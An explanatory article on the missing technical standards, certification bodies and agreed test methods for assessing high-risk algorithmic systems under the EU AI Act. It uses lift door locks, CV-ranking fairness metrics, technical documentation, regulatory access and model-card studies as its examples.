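# Missing technical standards and certification bodies for high-risk algorithmic systems

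## High-risk systems and the steps from a legal duty to a verdict

A high-risk algorithmic system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because its errors can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public summary of the European Union law of that name, gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or identifies people remotely by their faces. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank.

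Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also write technical documentation describing the system's purpose, design, data, testing and risks. Someone then has to judge whether the system does all this well enough. For physical products, regulators and manufacturers make that judgment with the help of technical standards, which are published specifications of how to do, measure or test something, and certification bodies, which examine a product and formally state that it meets set requirements. For high-risk algorithmic systems, most such standards and certification bodies were still missing in December 2026.

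### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act requires a formal check before sale only for high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk through Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws for goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses.

Under the Annex I route, a system must meet two conditions. It must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must be a type that needs an independent body's assessment before it goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as a part whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

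The second half of that definition can cover a system that its provider did not intend for safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe an AI system that times the closing of lift doors and detects obstacles between them. Even if the provider only wanted an efficient lift, the system counts as a safety component because a malfunction could injure a passenger. Software that recommends music in a connected toy does not count, because a wrong recommendation would not injure anyone. The July amendment, which came after this draft, excludes software that serves only convenience or efficiency, but it keeps the exception for software whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the lift example should still hold.

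For some sectors, including vehicles and, since July 2026, machinery, the Act classifies the system but few of its other provisions apply. The detailed AI requirements for these products are to come through the sector's own laws.

Under this route, an AI system's risk category depends on the product it is part of, which critics consider a flaw. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its legal category. If the older product law does not require an independent assessment, the AI inside the product is not high-risk under Annex I, whatever it does. Their example is custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. An error could kill, yet most custom-made devices need no independent assessment. The objection seems sound, though lawmakers can close the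 gap sector by sector. The EU's machinery law, for example, already requires independent assessment of self-evolving machine-learning components that ensure safety functions.

Annex III instead lists uses, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk even if it is not part of a regulated product. CV-sorting software for recruitment is the standard example. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or do not materially influence a decision. A tool that only puts CVs into a common layout might qualify, while a tool that scores applicants and drops the bottom half would not. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities on request.

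The product route connects AI to an existing system of checks. EU lift law, for instance, goes back to 1995. Hiring software has no comparable history, so the checks on lifts are a good example of the full set.

### How a lift door lock gets its verdict

Each floor served by a lift has a landing door with a lock. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), which governs new lifts, requires a device that stops the car from starting "unless all landing doors are shut and locked". This legal requirement deliberately contains no measurements, because the directive sets only essential health and safety requirements and leaves the detail to standards. Without a legal requirement, nobody would have a duty to provide passengers with locked doors, and a regulator who found a car moving with the door open would have no breach to act on.

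The technical standard supplies the measurements. For example, the 2023 draft of *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026) requires the locking parts to engage by at least 7 millimetres before the electric safety device operates. Some standards also have legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the duties it covers (the presumption of conformity). Without a standard, each manufacturer would define "locked" in its own way. One assessor might require 10 millimetres and another accept 4, so they could reach opposite verdicts on the same lock without either misreading the law.

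The same draft sets out how to test the lock. A machine drives it through one million cycles at about 60 a minute, which takes eleven and a half days without a break. Testers press on the lock with a set force for five minutes and subject it to a shock equal to a 4-kilogram mass falling half a metre. Their instruments must measure forces and distances to within 1 per cent. The lock passes these mechanical tests if it shows no wear, deformation or breakage that could affect safety. That wording leaves some room for judgement, but every laboratory is judging a lock worn in the same way. Without the test, no one would know whether a particular lock met the standard.

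Passing tests on individual parts does not show that the whole lift is safe. Conformity assessment is the procedure that demonstrates whether a product fulfils the specified requirements, and it can cover the design, the production process and the finished installation as well as laboratory results. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the procedures in the lift directive, which include a final inspection, the verification of a single lift, and full quality assurance combined with an examination of the design. In some sectors the manufacturer may do the whole assessment alone, which is called internal control. Third-party assessment is done by a body independent of both the maker and the user. The lift directive requires manufacturers to involve notified bodies, which are assessment bodies that an EU member state has designated for the task. When it adopted the directive, the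 European Union stated that the essential requirements guarantee the intended safety only if appropriate assessment procedures ensure compliance.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements. The certificate records the outcome of the assessment, so the building's owner, the insurer and the inspector do not each have to repeat it. But the European Commission warns lift companies about "voluntary certificates" from certifiers who are not acting as notified bodies. Unless a specific law provides for them, these certificates have no value when market surveillance or customs officials check a product, although a buyer could easily mistake them for certificates from a notified body.

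Assessment bodies also need to be checked. Accreditation is a national authority's confirmation that such a body is competent and impartial. Without it or equivalent scrutiny, a manufacturer could choose the most lenient assessor and receive a certificate that looked like any other. By 2014, EU lawmakers had concluded that the criteria in the 1995 lift law were not enough to ensure uniformly high performance among notified bodies, and they tightened them. They made accreditation the preferred proof of competence, though a member state may evaluate a body by other means if it shows its evidence to the Commission and the other member states.

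Market surveillance authorities are public regulators that check products already on the market and can order corrections or impose fines. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules treats this work and conformity assessment as complementary and "equally necessary". An assessor sees a product at particular moments, often before series production starts. Without later checks, a manufacturer could let quality slip after certification, or skip certification altogether, and face no consequences until somebody was hurt.

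### Terms that people often confuse

Unlike a law, a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer may choose another technical solution as long as it meets the legal requirements. But following the standard gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, which, as the European Commission explains, shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. A manufacturer that chooses another solution has to prove conformity itself. It therefore matters who writes the standard, because a document that no parliament voted on can end up determining what counts as good enough.

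An audit differs from certification, though people also use the two terms interchangeably. In an audit, someone gathers evidence about a system or an organisation and compares it with criteria. The result may be a list of findings with no overall verdict. In certification, the certifier decides whether the system or organisation meets requirements fixed beforehand, and issues that decision in its own name. Certifiers often audit before they decide, but many audits are never meant to lead to a certificate.

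A certifier attests to a product, a process or a management system, while an accreditation body attests to the certifier. Calling a hiring tool "accredited" therefore confuses the two terms. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. It evaluates assessors against international standards that set separate requirements for testing laboratories, inspection bodies and two kinds of certifier.

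Certifiers of management systems must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, while certifiers of products, processes and services must meet ISO/IEC 17065. A quality management system is an organisation's set of documented procedures for developing, checking and monitoring its products. A certificate for it shows that the company has such procedures and follows them, but not that any particular product works. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies preferred ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's procedure involving a notified body, reasoning that the assessor must examine a system's technical documentation as well as audit the quality management system.

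A sales brochure for hiring software may well confuse certification of how the vendor manages AI with certification of the tool itself. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers only how organisations manage AI. A vendor could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, follow all its written procedures, and still sell a tool that ranks qualified applicants at the bottom. The European Commission also considers the standard's goals and definitions different from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it has requested a separate European standard for that system.

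### The gap in the new AI laws

The AI Act is one of several new laws that set duties and give a regulator power to enforce them, but much of what connects a duty to a verdict on a particular system does not yet exist. In the EU, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, both later than first planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then. It covers the provider's quality management procedures, and the others were still in development. A notified body that examines a lift can measure the engagement of the door lock to a fraction of a millimetre, but no harmonised AI standard sets how reliably the software timing the doors must detect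 a hand. The gap is wider for CV-sorting software, because no older product law covers it and the provider assesses its own system. The regulator will be able to fine the provider for failing its duty of appropriate accuracy, although there is no agreed limit on how often the software may rank the wrong person first and no agreed method for measuring it.

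## Why a duty without a specified test cannot be fully assessed

Under the AI Act, software that ranks job applicants must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider has to decide what that means for its own product before selling it, and a regulator who later doubts the product has to decide again. The argument that neither can fully assess the product against such a duty has four premises:

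1. To assess a system is to compare it with a stated requirement, by a method that competent assessors would apply alike.
2. Duties such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy name no measure, threshold or method.
3. Where no standard or official guidance supplies them, each assessor must choose.
4. Reasonable choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

If all four are true, a regulator can confirm that a provider addressed its duty, but not that the provider met it. For example, one yes-or-no item in *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A provider whose software is wrong about half of all applicants can truthfully answer yes, as long as it has documented that figure.

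### Assessment and agreement between assessors

In established fields, such as testing lift door locks or auditing company accounts, assessors use agreed metrics and procedures, so a pass from one means much the same as a pass from another. Auditors of AI do not have these yet, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

People can assess algorithmic systems without an agreed method. Journalists at ProPublica, a US news organisation, had no official test to follow when they investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Verma and colleagues count their investigation as an audit that revealed racial bias. Anyone with the data could repeat ProPublica's measurement of how often the tool was wrong about black and white defendants. But the tool's developer and some researchers disputed ProPublica's conclusion that the difference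 between the two groups made the tool biased, because they judged fairness by other measures.

Requiring full agreement among assessors is also too strict, since even the lift standard lets a laboratory judge whether wear on a lock could affect safety. The first premise is more plausible if it requires only that competent assessors agree about most systems and differ only about borderline ones.

### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

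The European Commission's *Article 15* sets no figure or measure for the duty. It only obliges the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A neighbouring requirement, that systems be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, gives no clear point at which a system is resilient enough. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the article lists none, so providers must choose their own. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, also notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

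Open wording is reasonable because no single figure could suit both a tool that ranks CVs and one that looks for tumours. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concedes that even standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should mainly set general requirements for how providers choose metrics and thresholds and show that the choice is suitable. Two providers could follow such a standard and still hold similar tools to different thresholds. AI auditing is young, and assessors have not yet settled on common measures, though they might in time do so on their own, as other professions have.

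The duty still has some force. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so a regulator can repeat the measurement and hold a provider to its declared figure, but the provider chooses which figure to declare.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs, 500 of them are qualified, and a CV-ranking tool selects 280 for interview, of whom 220 are qualified. The provider could report that 79 per cent of the people selected were qualified, that the tool made the right decision about 66 per cent of applicants (by selecting 220 qualified people and rejecting 440 unqualified ones), or that it found only 44 per cent of the qualified applicants. All three figures are correct, but the provider has a commercial incentive to report the first. If an assessor required at least 70 per cent without specifying the measure, the tool would pass on the first figure and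 fail on the other two.

### One CV-ranking tool, two verdicts

The conflict is sharper when an assessor looks at men and women separately. Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 are men and 400 are women, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants selected | 180 of 600 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.83 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 150 of 300 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
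| Unqualified applicants selected | 30 of 300 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1.50 |

One assessor compares overall selection rates using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Here it is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. New York City's law on audits of hiring tools also uses this ratio. According to the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one generally is not. The tool passes this four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978 and which the federal government is now moving to withdraw.

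The other assessor looks only at qualified applicants. The tool selects 50 per cent of the qualified men and 35 per cent of the qualified women, a ratio of 0.70, so it fails under the same cut-off.

Both choices are defensible. Comparing selection rates needs only data that an employer already holds, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of who is qualified. But it can hide a tool's mistakes. This tool rejects 130 qualified women and selects 30 unqualified ones, who raise the women's selection rate and help the tool pass. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes one way this could happen. When outcomes are harder to predict for one group, a model tends to give its members less extreme scores, so fewer of them reach the top of a ranking. The model underrates strong candidates from that group and overrates weak ones.

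The assessor who looks at qualified applicants must first decide which applicants are qualified. The EEOC accepts several kinds of evidence that a selection method suits a job, including evidence that its results are statistically linked to job performance or that its content represents the work. An assessor who relied on job performance would have no data for the people the tool rejected. The agency also cautions that evidence good enough to justify a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using the same method to rank people.

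Assessors can also differ about how much of the hiring process to examine. If interviews follow the CV tool and the whole process shows no adverse impact, US agencies do not usually expect an employer to evaluate the tool separately. But a provider that sells the tool to hundreds of employers has no single hiring process to assess.

If these 1,000 applicants are a random sample of the people whom the tool will rank, the observed ratio of 0.83 may also differ from the true ratio by chance. The usual method uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/100 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600), or about 0.107. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio from about 0.68 to 1.03. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule and with one that slightly favours women. With 100 applicants in the same proportions, the interval runs from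 about 0.43 to 1.61. Rejecting one more woman in that smaller group would lower the ratio to 0.75 and change the result from a pass to a fail.

Under the four-fifths rule, a gap larger than the threshold may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". An assessor still has to decide what is significant in practical terms.

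More data would narrow the intervals but not settle the dispute. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the intervals would run from about 0.82 to 0.85 for all applicants and from about 0.68 to 0.72 for qualified ones. The two assessors would then disagree, with great confidence, about whether the tool passes.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold at once

A better tool could satisfy both assessors, because men and women in this example are equally likely to be qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the relevant property, which here is being qualified. When base rates differ, some common measures of fairness conflict unless the tool is perfect.

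The dispute over COMPAS is the best-known case. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of high-scoring black and white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants and found both descriptions accurate.

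She then showed why they can be true together. Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who receive a high score, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who do not. These quantities always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

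In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs in the equation. It is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting PPV or FNR differ between the groups.

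Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- The probabilities are well calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70 per cent have the property.
- People who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
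- People who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Let x be the average score of people in a group without the property, and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x(1 − p)/p = 1 − y. If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation holds for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

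The theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to software, so replacing the tool with recruiters would not avoid it. Allowing small tolerances would not avoid it either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come very close to all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. Wider tolerances would leave more room, but somebody would have to set them.

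The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which are not among these three conditions, and even a perfectly accurate tool can fail it. If 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women were qualified, a tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have an impact ratio of 0.60, below the required 0.80.

A standard for hiring software would therefore have to choose which measure takes priority, or how far each may fall short. It could require providers to report every measure, which would inform a regulator but not settle whether the software passes. The right choice may also depend on the use. Chouldechova thinks that equal selection rates can suit employment, where the law may require them, but finds them hard to justify for predicting reoffending. She regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If she is right, choosing a measure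 is a decision about values, which a committee of engineers cannot settle from the data.

### Broad duties in negligence and data protection law

A lawyer might find the demand for a specified test too strict, because negligence law requires reasonable care without attaching a number to it, and courts have applied it for generations. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause.

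European data protection law requires security "appropriate" to the risk. In 2023, in a case that followed the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. It also held that national courts must examine the actual measures and that the organisation must prove they were appropriate. Some scholars want to clarify in a similar way what the AI Act requires. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, borrows a concept from safety regulation to help decide which controls are "appropriate".

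Broad duties like those in negligence and data protection law can be enforced, but these laws became more predictable because courts and regulators worked out, case by case, what they required. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so that work has barely begun for them.

A negligence court also usually has a specific accident to examine and can ask which precaution would have prevented it. An applicant whom a CV tool wrongly ranks 400th will probably never find out, and the fault may be visible only as a rate across many applicants. Placing the burden of proof on the provider helps a regulator by settling who loses when the evidence is unclear, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

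### Tests that a regulator devises itself

Without waiting for the courts, a regulator could collect CVs, ask experienced recruiters to grade them, and compare the tool's ranking with theirs. In extreme cases the choice of test would hardly matter. If the tool selected the same men as before but only 20 women, all of them qualified, the ratio would be 0.17 for all applicants and 0.20 for qualified ones, and both assessors would fail the tool.

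In closer cases, the provider can reply that its own test was just as reasonable and that it could not have known the regulator's test in advance. Regulators in two member states could also devise different tests and disagree about the same product. If regulators solved these problems by agreeing on a test, publishing it and using it consistently, official guidance would exist and the third premise would no longer hold.

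The four-fifths rule is guidance of this kind, and a government can easily undo it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, under which employers can be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027, but no final rule had yet appeared and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

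The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, or end private and state-law claims. US employers may soon have a legal duty without the number that the EEOC used to judge whether they had met it. European providers of hiring software are starting from roughly the same position.

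### Duties that need no threshold

Some duties can be assessed without a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically. An assessor can run the system and look for the log, and two assessors would be unlikely to disagree about whether it exists.

It is harder to say whether the log is good enough, because the same article requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A provider with conventional logs could reasonably disagree. A standard could settle at least part of the question by setting a minimum, which the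 JRC suggests could include timestamps, software versions and users' decisions.

Given these objections, the four premises support a narrower conclusion than they first seemed to. Without an agreed test, a regulator can still establish that a log or a document is missing, that a system is less accurate than its provider declared, or that it would fail every reasonable test. For a system between clearly bad and clearly good, the regulator can reach a decision and defend it in court, but cannot show that another competent assessor would have had to decide the same way. A standard would give assessors a common basis for their verdicts, though it would not guarantee wise ones, and an early standard might entrench a poor method. At present, a European regulator examining the CV tool could correctly calculate both 0.83 and 0.70 and would have no official reason to prefer either.

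## What technical documentation lets a regulator check

A regulator needs the provider's test results to calculate either ratio, and the technical documentation is the first place to look for them. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, a provider must write this documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. It must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

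The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. The provider must describe the system's purpose, versions, hardware and user interface, and explain how it built the system. That explanation covers the main design choices, what the system optimises for, the origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data, the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity, and the tests, with reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other points cover foreseeable risks, accuracy for particular groups of people, the choice of performance metrics, risk management, later changes and monitoring after sale.

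The provider must also list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail how it met the requirements. Providers currently have to write that description for the accuracy requirement, because the only harmonised standard published by October 2026, EN 18286, covers quality management.

### Reading the file, repeating the tests and judging the result

A reader can verify some of this from the documents alone, such as whether the test reports are dated and signed and whether there is a separate accuracy figure for women. The reader can also check the arithmetic and look for contradictions. If the CV tool's provider reports that 79 per cent of the selected applicants were qualified, the results should show 220 qualified people among 280 selected. If the instructions offer the tool for German and Polish CVs but every test CV was in English, the reader can ask the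 provider to explain the mismatch.

Documentation alone doesn't show whether the reported figures are true. To confirm that the tool selects 35 per cent of qualified women, an assessor has to run the same version on the same test CVs and count the women it selects. The assessor also has to check the training data itself. A provider might describe its data as ten years of hiring decisions from forty employers, and only someone who opens the data can see that one employer supplied most of them.

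For some items, the assessor needs a benchmark from outside the file, even when the figures in it are true. Annex IV requires a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics". The provider of the CV tool could argue that recruiters read only the shortlist, so what matters is how many people on it are qualified. That argument is coherent, but it does not establish that finding 44 per cent of the qualified applicants is good enough. The assessor also needs an outside benchmark to judge the provider's trade-offs between requirements and the risks it decided to accept.

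*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes controls, which are checks on documents and processes, from tests of how a system behaves. It classifies five of its seven methods for checking robustness as tests. But several of the five, as worded, only require an assessor to check whether somebody has tested the system, for example by exposing it to extreme loads. The assessor could do that from the documentation without running the software.

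A provider may also be unable to document parts of its own product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on recruitment tools that use another company's language model to score applicants. The provider of such a tool can record its prompts and run ablation tests, in which it removes one attribute from a CV and observes how the score changes. If the model is closed, however, its developer owes the provider only high-level information. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities receive the fuller documentation. A regulator could therefore know more about the model than the company legally responsible for the hiring tool. Under the AI Act, the two companies should close this gap through a written agreement, though a small provider may have little bargaining power.

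### What a regulator can demand

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities access to documents, datasets and, under stricter conditions, source code. General EU product law also lets them inspect premises unannounced, and acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*). Regulators need more than these legal powers, as the CV tool shows.

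| What the regulator wants | Legal condition | What it needs to make use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Relevant and necessary for its task | Staff who understand both test statistics and recruitment |
| Training, validation and test data | The same, with security safeguards for remote access | Data analysts, secure storage, and a record of which applicants are women |
| Its own tests | General product law, with regard to the risk | The version that employers use, realistic CVs, and recruiters to grade them |
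| Source code | A reasoned request, a need for the code to assess conformity, and proof that checks based on data and documents were exhausted or insufficient | Software engineers and, usually, the trained model as well |

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou find the conditions vague because the Act gives no examples of when access is "relevant" or "necessary". A reluctant provider could dispute both. They also report that critics of the original proposal warned the datasets might no longer exist when a regulator asks for them. Keeping them could conflict with data protection law, which generally requires organisations to hold as little personal data as possible.

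In a machine-learning system, the source code determines how the system learns and runs, but the scores depend on parameters that the system learned from data. Article 74 mentions the code but not the parameters. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, which governs assessment by notified bodies, gives them access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. It also lets a notified body demand further tests and requires it to run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. These powers do not apply to the CV tool, because its provider assesses it alone.

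Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have narrower access to documentation. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, they obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not show whether somebody's rights were infringed, the bodies can ask that authority to organise a test of the system.

### Queries alone, or the model and its data

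An assessor with what researchers call black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. For the CV tool, the assessor could submit each CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because queries produce concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Querying also requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. The quality of the evidence depends on the access, and the assessor must query the version that employers use.

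*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) argues that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An assessor with access to a model's inner workings can search for failures more effectively, interpret how the model reaches its outputs, and retrain it to see what changes. Access to data, documents and the results of internal tests lets the assessor examine the development process and choose better tests.

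The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the minimum and the other what a thorough audit requires. Suppose the CV tool marks applicants down for part-time work, which is more common among women. Swapping first names would not reveal this, because the work history stays the same. An assessor who could see the training data might notice that past recruiters had rejected most applicants who had worked part-time, and would then know which queries to try. Access to the model typically does not include the training data, so it might not be enough on its own.

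### A self-certification that found what the documents had missed

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out an assessment on facial emotion recognition software from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They used Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. They had time to examine only reliability and fairness.

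The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions with an accuracy of about 54 per cent, roughly twice what guessing would achieve. Further tests showed that its confidence in its answers was about 27 per cent. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38. The maximum for four answers is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the model gave all four emotions almost equal probability. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not reveal this. The original data also lacked any record of age, gender or race, so the researchers could not check the model for fairness.

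The researchers then added images and demographic labels and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent and confidence to 79 per cent, and they concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

That pass depends on debatable thresholds. The minimum accuracy was 60 per cent, and the paper gives no source for it. The researchers also accepted a gap of almost 8 percentage points between racial groups without an external limit. Accuracy was 46 per cent for people aged 70 and over, which they recorded as a known limitation because older people are not the installation's main audience. If the 79 and 68 per cent figures refer to the same images, the new model is overconfident by more than ten percentage points. Buscemi and colleagues include a check for this mismatch.

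Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that even a stricter pass would not have amounted to compliance with the AI Act. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the Act was final. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. Completing it also does not replace the Act's conformity assessment, which ends with the provider's EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a system for monitoring the product after sale.

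### How complete and accurate AI documentation is

There is little direct evidence about Annex IV files, because the duty to write them does not apply yet and authorities must keep the files they obtain confidential. The closest large studies are of model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On average, the model-card information was 19.5 per cent complete. Almost every model had an entry in the description field, but only 211 entries had any substance. The tool may have missed information that developers put in unusual places, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

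In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) also found large gaps when they had four people check the cards of 500 popular models that classify the sentiment of a text. About 80 per cent of the models lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation, and 96 per cent had none on bias, risks and limitations. The researchers also ran the models and concluded that about 88 per cent of developers had overstated performance. Scores can fall on new data without any dishonesty, but a regulator who relied on the cards would still have been misinformed.

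Developers document some subjects much more often than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that over 90 per cent covered architecture and evaluation metrics, while only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs.

Automated writing could fill such gaps, but it introduces errors. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of the cards its tool wrote were entirely correct. The others usually had a mistake in only one section, typically a number or fact that did not match the developer's files, so an assessor would need those files to catch it.

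Model cards are voluntary, so documentation may be better where the law requires it. Medical devices are a closer comparison, because manufacturers need clearance to sell them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Of these summaries, 47 per cent omitted the study design and 95.5 per cent omitted the demographic characteristics of the people studied. The manufacturers' confidential submissions may contain more. Reporting has improved on demographic bias, which was assessed for 19 per cent of the devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2.5 per cent of earlier ones.

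### Checklists and assurance cases

A complete and accurate file can still fail to explain why the system complies. Checklists do not help much. Punzi and colleagues, for example, turned the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions, one of which is how the developers chose their evaluation metrics. A provider can give a truthful but poor answer and still move on to the next question.

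An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims to evidence. The provider states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and explains for each one what the evidence is and why it supports the claim. For the CV tool, the main claim might be that it is accurate enough to decide whom employers interview. The supporting claims could be:

- The tool finds enough of the qualified applicants. In a test with 1,000 CVs, it found 44 per cent.
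- It works equally well for men and women. It found 50 per cent of the qualified men and 35 per cent of the qualified women.
- The test CVs resemble those that employers receive. The provider compared them by occupation, language and age.
- The provider tested the version now on sale. The version records match.

This form makes the problems hard to overlook. The evidence offered for the claim of equal treatment contradicts it. If the test CVs are unrepresentative, the first two claims also lose their support, whereas a checklist would show one "no" among several "yes" answers. The first claim also lacks a benchmark for "enough".

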